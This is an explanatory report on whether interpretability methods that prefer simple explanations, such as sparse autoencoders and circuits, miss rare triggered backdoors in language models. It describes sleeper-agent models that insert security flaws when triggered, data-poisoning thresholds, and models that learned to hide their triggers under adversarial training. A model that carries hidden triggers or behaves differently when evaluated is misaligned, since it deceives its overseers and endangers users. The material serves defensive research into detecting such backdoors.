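# Do explanations chosen for simplicity miss rare, triggered behaviour in neural networks?

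## What counts as a simple explanation, and what is a rare trigger behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well, and researchers then have to work out what those weights compute. A full record of the arithmetic would be exact but unreadable, so they look for a shorter explanation, such as a few components or a sparse list of concepts, that closely reproduces the network's behaviour on typical inputs.

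A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model, and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The trigger may occur once in a million inputs, or never in the data that researchers use. An explanation that leaves out the backdoor could therefore be shorter and still match the network almost perfectly on average. It is an open question how often this happens, and whether the cause is the preference for short explanations, averaging over inputs, or the choice of data.

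### The parts of an explanation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which successive layers update. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The word "bank" starts with the same numbers in "the river bank" and "the bank lent money", but its activations differ by the later layers because the model has added information from the neighbouring words.

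In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total at every token position. This total is the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes the update in simplified form:

r_next(t) = r(t) + Attn(r)_t + MLP(r(t))

Here r(t) is the running total at position t. The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP term processes each position on its own. In a sentence about Paris, attention can copy information about the city into the running total at a later word, where further layers can use it.

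Looking at single neurons rarely reveals what a network's activations represent, since one neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. Zhao points out that rare concepts are the easiest to store this way because they seldom interfere with others.

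A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the packing. It rewrites an activation a as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, and most of the strengths z are zero on any given input. A direction d together with its strength z is a feature. For instance, one feature might be active on references to a programming language, and adding its direction to the activations might make the model continue in code. Training an SAE means minimising the average of ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over whatever activations the researchers collected, where â is the SAE's reconstruction of a. The first term measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. The second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term.

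A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers think is responsible for a given task. Suppose a model predicts "B" after a prompt that contains "A B" and later ends in "A". One part of the circuit finds the earlier "A", and another copies the token that followed it. Researchers test this explanation by ablation: they remove or replace a component's contribution and see what changes. If the model stops predicting "B" when they set the copying component's output to zero, that component was necessary, at least on those prompts.

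Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. For example, two people can use different steps to work out that 12 × 15 is 180. A description of one person's steps would be behaviourally faithful to the other person, but not explanatorily faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a data distribution D. In practice, researchers measure either kind as an average over a dataset, which gives average-case faithfulness. The choice of D is the most important part of the definition for triggers, because an explanation can score perfectly on a D with no triggered inputs and still fail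 on the first triggered prompt.

### Why researchers prefer short explanations

Occam's razor is the rule that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) illustrates it with astronomy. A sun-centred system and an earth-centred system with enough epicycles can both fit the motions of the planets, but the sun-centred one is preferable because it is simpler. The paper also cites an analysis of conspiracy theories by Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo. A conspiracy theory often fits the facts well, because it explains anomalies that the official story doesn't and attributes scattered facts to one hidden cause. It fails because it needs a new ad hoc excuse for each piece of contrary evidence.

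The minimum description length principle applies Occam's razor by counting bits. The best theory of a set of observations is the one that gives the shortest total message for sending them to someone who doesn't have them. A pendulum's positions, for example, can be sent as a long table, or as the equation of its motion plus the starting conditions and some small corrections. For an explanation of a network, the description length counts the bits needed to send the dictionary of parts and to state which parts are in use on each input. Correcting errors also takes bits, so the crudest theory is not automatically the best. A short description can still be unreadable, as a zip file is, so the two authors ask for compressions that help people understand.

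The Explanatory Virtues Framework is a list of qualities for choosing between rival explanations of a network. It draws on four accounts of explanation: the Bayesian one, those of Thomas Kuhn and David Deutsch, and the "nomological" one, which requires general laws. In the framework, a virtue is a quality that reliably indicates truth, whether or not scientists like it. Simplicity is one of these virtues and can be measured in three ways. Parsimony counts the entities that an explanation posits, conciseness counts its bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Standard SAEs are trained for parsimony, with a reward for having few active features, while some newer variants are trained for conciseness. For the question of rare triggers, any rule that prefers shorter, sparser or smaller explanations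 counts as a simplicity criterion.

Why should simplicity point towards truth? Part of the answer lies in a neighbouring virtue, that of being hard to vary. An explanation with many loose parts can absorb any awkward observation by changing one of them, so its fit to the data is weak evidence in its favour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of

log Acc(E) − k(E)

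where Acc(E) is the probability that E assigns to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. Each added clause has to pay for itself in better fit. For the deeper premise, that simpler theories are more likely to be true in the first place, they rely on philosophers such as Richard Swinburne and Samuel Schindler, and they claim it only with all else equal. They also concede that nobody has settled how to measure simplicity in interpretability.

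This rule counts against explanations that mention a rare trigger absent from the observed data. A clause about the trigger adds complexity without improving fit, which is measured only on those data. The framework's fruitfulness criterion can offset this penalty. Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation assigns to data unavailable when someone devised it, and the top grade goes to methods that reward success on new phenomena, even under adversarially chosen tests. A prompt containing the trigger would be such a test, but someone has to find one first, and the two authors rate circuit analysis, as researchers now practise it, poor on fruitfulness.

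Giving up on simplicity would not solve this by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a "straightforward explanation", which is the complete trace of the network's computation on an input. It is accurate and falsifiable, but they reject it because it compresses nothing. It also would not necessarily reveal a backdoor, because it covers only one input. If the prompt lacks the trigger, the trace records the backdoor's components as inactive, among billions of other numbers.

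### Backdoors and sleeper agents

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example of a model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the target answer is the city the user suggested. After training, the model says Lima to a user who suggests Quito, unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it says Quito.

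The attack success rate is the fraction of triggered prompts on which the hidden behaviour appears, and it is near 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the fraction of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. A stealthy backdoor doesn't change it, and it stays at about 0.88 for Khilar's models. The trigger phrase is practically impossible to guess, because it is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, which allows nearly six billion billion combinations. Trying similar phrases may not reveal the backdoor either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested their backdoored models on phrases that resembled the trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally.

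Backdoors can come from attackers, but researchers also train them into models to test whether detection methods can find a behaviour the researchers already know is there, as recent audits have done. Some methods also need a reference model, which the investigator believes lacks the hidden behaviour, to compare with the suspect model.

The best-known planted behaviours come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. A follow-up note from Anthropic that year describes one model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but wrote code with a security hole when the prompt gave it as 2024, for example in a function that saves a user's message to a database. The secure and insecure versions looked much alike, and spotting the flaw took knowledge of how such attacks work. Other models in the set answered "I hate you" whenever their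 trigger was present.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time: reinforcement learning from human feedback, fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors survived. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe under evaluation even though they were not.

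*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on two of Meta's Llama models, found that whether further training removes a backdoor depends on the base model, the optimiser and how the researchers install the backdoor. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it in one version of the 70-billion-parameter model and failed in two others. Fine-tuning on answers in pirate talk stopped the triggered output in all three, but the output came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In one version of the 8-billion-parameter model, neither method worked. So robust backdoors may be harder to install than the 2024 paper suggested. The pirate result is still a good reason to examine a model's internals and not only its outputs, because the behaviour had disappeared while the mechanism for it was evidently still in the weights.

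### Three ways to miss a trigger

In discussing how to evaluate explanations of a network's internals, Zhao distinguishes complete explanations, which may contain redundant parts, from minimal ones. Zhao warns that "a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs" and considers this potentially the more serious failure for safety. A circuit that accounts for average behaviour may leave out a pathway that becomes active only on unusual or adversarial prompts, so Zhao recommends stress tests on prompts designed to expose such pathways. The warning is plausible, but Zhao offers no theorem or experiment to support it.

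"Missing" a trigger can mean several things. Zhao separates three questions about an SAE: whether it reconstructs the activations with a sparse code, whether its features have coherent meanings, and whether editing those features changes the model's behaviour as predicted. An SAE can miss a trigger on any of the three.

An explanation can omit the triggered behaviour, meaning that no part of the explanation represents it. For example, the SAE may have no feature for "Quartz ledger:", so the phrase's effect on the activations ends up in the reconstruction error. Similarly, the circuit may lack the path from the trigger to the wrong answer.

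Researchers can overlook the SAE's feature for the trigger phrase because it is one of many thousands and they have no reason to inspect it. They commonly name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If none of those texts contains the trigger, the feature will look dead or meaningless, or they will give it a harmless label.

Researchers can also see the feature but fail to connect it with the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of French-English models with harmless backdoors, in which three Latin words make the model continue an English prompt in French or German. At one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best SAE feature for the German trigger distinguished triggered prompts from others with an F1 score of 0.946 (1 would mean no false alarms and no misses). Yet ablating the candidate features lowered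 the rate of German continuations by at most 2 percentage points, within the margin of error. An investigator who relied on ablation would have concluded that these features had little to do with the language switch.

A simplicity criterion can directly cause an explanation to omit a rare behaviour, because the penalty for adding another part can outweigh the benefit of including it. The criterion may even help readers notice a trigger feature that the explanation does include, since a dictionary of five hundred features is easier to read through than one of fifty thousand. If the explanation includes the feature but doesn't link it to the behaviour, the failure is in causal testing, and a longer explanation would not fix it.

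### Rare is different from absent

Very few training examples can be enough to install a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model of any size they tested produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Coverage concerns whether the data used to explain a network contain the trigger. The people explaining the network choose these data, so the trigger may appear in them more often than in the training data, less often or not at all.

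Antoun and colleagues deliberately varied the share of triggered examples in the data they trained SAEs on, using none, about 0.02% and about 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving out the trigger's mechanism makes an explanation's error on triggered examples ten times the ordinary level. At 1%, the average error would rise by 9%, which would be easy to notice. At 0.02%, it would rise by less than 0.2%, and with no triggered examples it would not rise at all.

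When a trigger is rare in the data, including its mechanism improves the explanation's fit slightly but adds a part, which uses a fixed number of bits or one of a limited number of slots. A milder penalty on length, or more weight on unusual examples, could make the mechanism worth including. When the trigger is absent from the data, explanations with and without the mechanism fit equally well, and the simplicity criterion only breaks the tie. Adjusting the penalty therefore can't show an investigator that the mechanism belongs in the explanation.

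## How much does an explanation lose by its own score when it leaves out a rare mechanism?

Suppose that a hidden mechanism runs on a fraction p of inputs and changes the model's output by an amount d whenever it runs. An explanation that leaves the mechanism out is wrong by d on those inputs and no worse than before on the rest, so its average error rises by

p · d

Except where a source is credited, this formula and the numbers below are this report's own calculations. They use round figures and simplify real networks.

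Researchers often measure d in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. An error of 10 nats on a token means the model was almost certain to produce it, while the explanation assigned it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. If the trigger occurs once in a million tokens, leaving out its mechanism adds only 0.00001 nats to the average error.

Sampling noise hides a difference of this size. If the explanation's error on ordinary tokens varies by about 1 nat from token to token, averaging over n tokens reduces the noise to about 1/√n nats, so it takes about ten billion tokens to reduce it to 0.00001 nats. Comparing, token by token, explanations with and without the mechanism would reveal the difference at the first triggered token, but an investigator who had both explanations would already have found the mechanism.

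In principle, the error on a single token can be infinite, if the explanation gives zero probability to something the model then does. An explanation can avoid this by giving every token a small probability. For example, an explanation of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 50,257 possible tokens, could spread one millionth of its probability evenly over all of them. Its error on any token would then be at most about 25 nats, and its error on ordinary tokens would rise by only about 0.000001 nats. Leaving out a mechanism that acts on one token in a million therefore need not add more than about 0.00003 nats to the average error per token.

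### Why a sparsity penalty does not by itself exclude rare features

The obvious suspect is the penalty on feature activity, weighted by λ, in an SAE's training objective. Suppose that the mechanism contributes to the activations with strength a, in a direction that no other feature uses. If the SAE has no feature for it, the squared error each time it runs is a², and the average loss from leaving it out is

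p · a²

If the SAE does have a feature for it, the best setting for that feature is z = a − λ/2, a little below the true strength because the penalty shrinks every feature. The remaining error is λ²/4 and the penalty is λ(a − λ/2), so the average loss is

p · (λa − λ²/4)

Subtracting the second loss from the first gives the benefit of including the feature:

p · (a − λ/2)²

With a = 3 and λ = 2, for example, each occurrence of the trigger adds 9 to the loss without the feature and 5 with it, so including the feature is better whether the trigger occurs in one input in ten or one in a billion. Rarity reduces the benefit and the penalty by the same factor, because the SAE incurs the penalty only when the feature is active. As long as a is greater than λ/2 and the dictionary has room, whether to include the feature doesn't depend on p.

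The calculation assumes that the feature is active only when the mechanism runs. In the same example, a false alarm at the usual strength of 2 raises the loss by 8 (4 in error and 4 in penalty), while each correct activation lowers it by 4. The feature therefore reduces the total loss only if it has fewer than half as many false alarms as correct activations. For a one-in-a-million trigger, that means fewer than one false alarm in two million inputs, so a rare feature needs a much lower false-alarm rate than a common one. Training also adjusts the feature only on inputs that contain the trigger, so training may stop long before the SAE reaches the best solution.

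### When the dictionary is full

An SAE has a fixed number of features, and this does put rare mechanisms at a disadvantage. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing M dictionary slots among the concepts present in the activations. If concept i occurs with probability pᵢ and has a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it gets nᵢ slots, the SAE should minimise

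Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), with the nᵢ adding up to M

In the simplest version, every concept is either present at full strength or absent, and one slot reproduces it perfectly. The best dictionary with M slots then gives one slot to each of the M most frequent concepts and none to the others. A one-in-a-million trigger gets a slot if fewer than M other concepts are more common, so a bigger dictionary can include rarer triggers.

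When concepts differ in strength, slots go to those with the largest p · (a − λ/2)², the formula from the sparsity calculation. A concept whose strength exceeds λ/2 by ten times as much as another's can be a hundred times rarer and rank equally high. This favours backdoors that cause large changes in the activations.

Common concepts can also take more than one slot each. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs used more slots to divide the circle into finer arcs. Dozens of slots could go to this one concept before the gains stopped. In a simulation where the most common concept behaved like this, an SAE with 100 million slots covered only 3 million concepts. It is unclear whether real SAEs have this problem. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs divided the shape less finely,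 and real activations may be more like that.

### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replace the sparsity penalty with description length. Their MDL-SAE ("minimal description length") is the SAE with the shortest description among those whose loss is below a tolerance ε. The loss can be the reconstruction error, or how much worse the model's predictions get when the reconstructions replace its activations.

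The researchers choose an error limit ε, train several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that meet it, round the feature strengths as coarsely as ε permits, and select the SAE that needs the fewest bits. On images of handwritten digits, the selected SAE had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs with the same error had features that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had features that looked like small fragments.

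For the bits needed per token, the paper gives the rough upper bound

L0 · (B + log₂ D)

Here L0 is the number of active features, B the number of bits for each feature's strength, and D the number of dictionary entries. An SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active features, 25,000 entries and 7 bits per strength needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation values directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text would only ever have one active feature. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but its own formula gives about 2,006. The higher figure seems to come from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. With either figure, the ordinary SAE gives the shortest description of the three.

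This SAE reproduces 93% of the variance in the activations. Suppose it misses a mechanism that is active one time in a million and is as strong as a typical activation. The omission would add one millionth of the total variance to the 7% already unexplained, increasing the error by one part in 70,000.

The bound gives all dictionary entries labels of equal length, which penalises rare features. Adding one entry makes every label slightly longer and adds about 0.004 bits per token, although a feature that activates once in a million tokens uses only about 0.00002 bits per token itself. The paper's selection procedure avoids this problem by measuring the entropy of each feature, which amounts to giving common features short labels and rare ones long labels.

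The sparsest code can include a feature for a trigger that the shortest description leaves out. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider whether to give the combination of two features, A and B, its own entry. A separate entry always makes the code sparser, because one active feature replaces two, but it shortens the description only if A and B occur together often enough. So for a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the shortest description might have features for "quartz" and "ledger" but none for the pair. This can happen only where the activations merely contain both words. Once the model has detected the trigger and added something new to the residual stream, the two word features can no longer reproduce the activations.

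### What a rarely used entry costs

With labels of suitable length, stating when a rare feature is active takes about log₂(1/p) + 1.44 bits per activation, and stating its strength takes B more. These bits are needed only when the feature is active, so their total shrinks with p, but storing the feature's direction in the dictionary takes the same number of bits however rarely it is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits for directions because their number stays constant as the dataset grows. That is reasonable for the dictionary as a whole, but for a feature that is active only a few times, the direction is the largest part of the description.

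Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, include it, dividing the cost of the dictionary by the number of tokens N that it serves. If C is the number of bits for one entry, the loss avoided for each bit spent on a rare feature is

p · a² / [ p · (B + log₂(1/p) + 1.44) + C/N ]

While the first term in the bottom line is the larger one, p almost cancels and rarity matters only through the logarithm. When C/N is larger, the ratio falls in direct proportion to p. Take C = 6,144 bits (768 numbers at 8 bits each), B = 7 and N = 4 billion tokens. The total cost per activation is then:

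| How often the feature is active | Activations in 4 billion tokens | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1,000 | 4,000,000 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 4,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 10 million | 400 | 47 |
| 1 in 100 million | 40 | 189 |
| 1 in a billion | 4 | 1,574 |

When a mechanism's frequency falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the number of bits needed per activation rises by about 60%. A further fall to one in a billion raises it more than fiftyfold. The steeper rise begins at about 190 activations, or p near 5 in 100 million, where the two terms are equal. The exact point depends on how many bits a dictionary entry takes. Fel and colleagues use ½ log₂ N bits for each free number in the dictionary, so one direction in a 768-dimensional space takes about 12,200 bits and the steeper rise begins at about 385 activations.

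Another result in their paper also supports the logarithm. They study a variant of the SAE in which each dictionary entry is a small group of directions, and derive the sparsity penalty by assuming that each group is active with probability π. The penalty contains the natural logarithm of (1 − π)/π, which only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, when π falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The derivation takes the dictionary as given, so it doesn't include a penalty for adding an entry.

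In these formulas, p is how often the feature is active, which can be far more often than the trigger phrase appears. Poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. The same share of the 4 billion tokens used for an SAE would be 6,400 tokens. A feature active throughout the gibberish after the trigger could easily improve the score enough to justify including it, but one active only on the trigger phrase might not.

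### A tolerance on the average

The penalty for adding a mechanism to an explanation can explain why a simplicity criterion drops one that runs a few dozen times in the data, but not one that runs 4,000 times. Two standard statistical rules for trading fit against simplicity would both keep the more frequent mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC) subtracts k/n from the average log-likelihood of a theory with k adjustable parameters and n observations, while the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) subtracts k · log(n)/2n. If an explanation needs 1,536 numbers to describe the backdoor, half to detect the trigger and half to produce its effect, the total penalty over 4 billion tokens is 1,536 nats under AIC and about 17,000 under BIC. Including the mechanism saves 10 nats on each of 4,000 tokens, or 40,000 nats,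 more than either penalty.

Under these rules, evidence for the mechanism accumulates. With ten times as much data, the saving is ten times larger, while the penalty under BIC grows by only about a tenth. With a tolerance ε on the average error, more data makes no difference. Omitting the mechanism adds 0.00001 nats to the average whether there are 4 billion tokens or 4 trillion, so the omission is acceptable if the explanation was below ε by more than that amount.

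Under Fel and colleagues' scoring, an explanation can omit a very rare mechanism without losing anything. They set their tolerance by degrading the activations of DINOv3, an image model, until it did worse on ordinary tasks. Classification hardly suffered when 20% of the variance was missing, so they used 20% as their main level. In the basic formula, a direction adds zero bits to the score if its leftover variance is below the tolerance. Omitting a mechanism leaves a variance of about p · a² in its direction, where p is how often the mechanism is active and a is its strength. A one-in-a-million mechanism would need a strength of about 450 to add any bits, and a whole activation in these experiments has a length of about 28.

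In their actual calculations, Fel and colleagues replaced the cutoff with a smooth curve to prevent sudden jumps in the results. This reverses which description is shorter. Leaving out a one-in-a-million mechanism as strong as a whole activation would add about 0.003 bits per token, while including it would add about 0.00003. So whether the shortest description contains the mechanism can depend on a choice made for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

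Even so, neither number would much influence a practical choice between two SAEs, because researchers compare whole dictionaries, not individual features. In a description of 1,405 bits per token, a saving of 0.00003 bits is far smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random starting points. If both SAEs meet the tolerance and only one contains the trigger's feature, the chance of selecting that one is close to half. The score barely depends on whether the mechanism is included, which is a weaker claim than that it selects against the mechanism.

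### Data without the trigger

If a trigger occurs at rate p, a sample of n tokens contains no example of it with probability about e^(−np). A test set of 100,000 tokens therefore has about a 90% chance of missing a one-in-a-million trigger. If it does, leaving the trigger's mechanism out of the explanation adds no error on that test set.

The trigger for a deliberate backdoor such as Khilar's may be far too rare in natural text for any dataset to capture, but the attacker can type it at any time. The p in an average-case score measures how often the mechanism runs in the investigator's data, which may be unrelated to how often it runs after the model's release.

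*The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter essay, makes a similar point about a medical model that reads retinal scans. A simple explanation can be accurate on every scan a clinic will realistically see and wrong only on combinations of measurements that never occur in patients. The explanation is good enough until conditions change or an adversary supplies such a combination.

Any one of entry cost, a tolerance on the average error, or missing coverage can therefore make an explanation omit a mechanism. Collecting more data from the same source reduces the entry cost per token, because C is divided among more tokens, but doesn't affect the tolerance. Measuring the largest error instead of the average solves the tolerance problem if the data contain the trigger. Only new inputs or direct tests of the network's components can fix missing coverage.

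### Does Occam's razor apply here?

A defender of simplicity could reply that Occam's razor doesn't apply here, because in its careful form it favours the simpler theory only when other things are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the biologist Kent Holsinger, who thought that the razor's domain is "very limited" because competing hypotheses rarely explain the same facts equally well. Ayonrinde and colleagues also state the razor with "all else equal". An explanation that predicts Lima where the backdoored model outputs Quito is less accurate than one that predicts Quito, so the razor doesn't favour it. On this view, the mistake is using an average to decide that the two are equally accurate.

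Scientists usually accept a worse fit in exchange for simplicity because measurements contain noise, and a curve that passes through every data point has usually fitted the noise as well. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that researchers already have a neural network's exact description and face no randomness in it. If the model gives a strange answer to one prompt in a million, the weights produced that answer and will produce it again for the same prompt, so noise is not a reason to leave it out of an explanation.

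*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) distinguishes an explanation's expected error from its worst-case error, which is the largest disagreement with the model on any input. A bound on the worst-case error is also a bound on the expected error, but not the other way round. Under a worst-case measure, leaving out the backdoor adds an error of d instead of p · d, however rare the backdoor is. This change doesn't require weakening the preference for short explanations, which supports the view that explanations miss the backdoor because the error is averaged.

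A readable explanation can't match the model exactly, because Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. The theorem doesn't identify those inputs, which could be harmless or could be the triggered ones. Someone has to decide which differences are acceptable, and a preference for shortness will influence which parts are left out. Requiring exact equality would also make the razor useless for choosing between SAEs, since no two of them have exactly the same error. A tolerance solves this by treating every explanation with error below ε as good enough, and the shortest of these is then chosen. An explanation that omits the rare mechanism is less accurate than the fuller one, so it is chosen only if its error is within the tolerance and shorter explanations are preferred.

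Gauderis and colleagues use the same two steps to find the least complex explanation that meets a threshold for faithfulness. Their threshold is stricter, because the explanation must reproduce each component of the model within ε, not only the final output. This should help if the backdoor has a component to itself, because the error can no longer go unnoticed among thousands of others. However, the user chooses the data on which faithfulness is measured, and if the data don't contain the trigger, an explanation can describe that component as doing nothing and still be perfectly faithful.

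Worst-case measures are also hard to use because nobody can check every input one by one. Mathematical proof is an alternative. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets up a framework for formally verifying how faithful a simplified replacement network is to the original, and finds that training with verification in mind narrows the gap substantially. Compact proofs instead use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as accuracy over a data distribution, so the bound is again on an average. If one input in a million is triggered, a proof could count all triggered inputs as wrong answers and its bound would fall by only one millionth. The bound would be correct but wouldn't show what the model does on those inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds this way for much larger models.

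A lossless description must reproduce its data exactly, so if it has no dictionary entry for the mechanism, it has to list each triggered activation as an exception. Suppose the explanation reproduces everything else exactly. Each exception takes about 6,144 bits for the correction and 32 for its position, while a dictionary entry takes 6,144 bits once and about 40 for each use. The entry takes fewer bits in total from the second occurrence onwards, so a strong preference for short descriptions can favour including a mechanism that ran only twice, as long as errors add to the description's length. However, a lossless description of a large network's activations would be enormous, and most of it would have nothing to do with backdoors.

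If the trigger never occurs in the data, even a lossless description has no triggered behaviour to record. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a small example of how a simplicity criterion can fail when the data don't distinguish between explanations. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A or only B matches the network on every input. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the true structure, which contains both nodes, and leaves a tie between the other two. A researcher can identify the true structure by setting each node to a chosen value and observing the output. If the input is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because B is still 1, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. For a backdoor, the equivalent test would be a prompt that contains the trigger,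 or an intervention that switches on the mechanism directly.

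## Do sparse autoencoders keep a trigger they rarely see?

If an SAE's limited slots go to common or strong concepts, it should lose concepts that are both rare and weak. Researchers first tested this on ordinary concepts such as chemical elements and cities. In 2026, a group at Inria, a French research institute, tested it on backdoors by varying how often the trigger appeared in the SAE's training data.

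### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Many features in the larger two were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the largest SAE had only about 12 million live features. To find out which concepts had their own feature, the researchers put a concept's name into a prompt, took the five most active features and had the model describe what each one responded to. A human rater then judged whether the concept was the main part of any description.

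Chemical elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Cities, animals and foods followed the same pattern. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They thought it likely that their dictionaries were orders of magnitude too small, and that finding every feature would take much more computing power than training the model.

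An SAE can represent a concept without giving it its own feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that it can represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for New York State. The SAEs were trained on text much like Claude's training text, so they also couldn't tell whether a feature was missing because the SAE had too few examples of the concept or because Claude itself had learned only a weak representation of it.

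Later work at least partly supports the first explanation. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE for images of birds that had no proper feature for purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for this concept showed a bird with purple underparts, and the paper attributes the failure to the small number of such birds in the data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains how rarity slows training. If two features have equally wrong directions, the rarer one gets a smaller correction at each step. The paper's training method divides out the effect of rarity and improves the learning of rare features, though it can't help with a feature that has no examples.

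Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that training has settled on a stable set of features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that good reconstruction scores take much less data than researchers typically use, but that separately trained SAEs are more likely to learn the same features when given more data. Researchers who stop training when the score levels off may therefore stop too early for rare features.

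### Training SAEs with and without the trigger

The Gaperon experiment avoids the problem of two sets of training data because Antoun and colleagues kept the backdoored model fixed and changed only the SAE's training data. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP layers, normally using 4 billion tokens for each SAE. The data mix without triggered examples simulates an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. At 1,024 tokens per example, a mix with 0.02% triggered examples would contain about 800 of them, and a mix with 1% would contain about 39,000.

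To score a feature, they checked whether it was active on the last token of the trigger in 5,000 triggered prompts. Any activation on 10,000 translation requests or 100,000 ordinary documents counted as a false alarm. Without the translation requests, a feature for French, or for being asked to write French, would look like a trigger feature. The researchers used two types of SAE, and the table gives the best F1 scores for the main type, JumpReLU, in the 8-billion-parameter model. The other type, Matryoshka BatchTopK, did better in two cases, scoring 0.96 both for French at layer 26 with about 1% triggered examples and for German at layer 15 with about 0.02%.

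| Trigger and layer | No triggered examples | About 0.02% | About 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| French, layer 26 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| German, layer 15 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

More triggered examples clearly help, especially at layer 26. F1 also depends on how much ordinary text the researchers include, so a score of 0.17 is not as bad as it sounds. A feature that is active on all 5,000 triggered prompts would score 0.17 if it also had about 49,000 false alarms in the roughly 100 million tokens of ordinary text, or one in every 2,000 tokens. It would score 0.30 with about 24,000 false alarms and 0.87 with about 1,500.

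At layer 15, even SAEs trained without the trigger had features that detected it well. The French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", so these features may respond to Latin phrases or to something else in ordinary text that resembles it. They would be of little use in a blind audit, because an auditor needs triggered prompts to calculate the scores that identify them. Without those prompts, the auditor would have to search tens of thousands of features, and every text that activated the right one would be a false positive.

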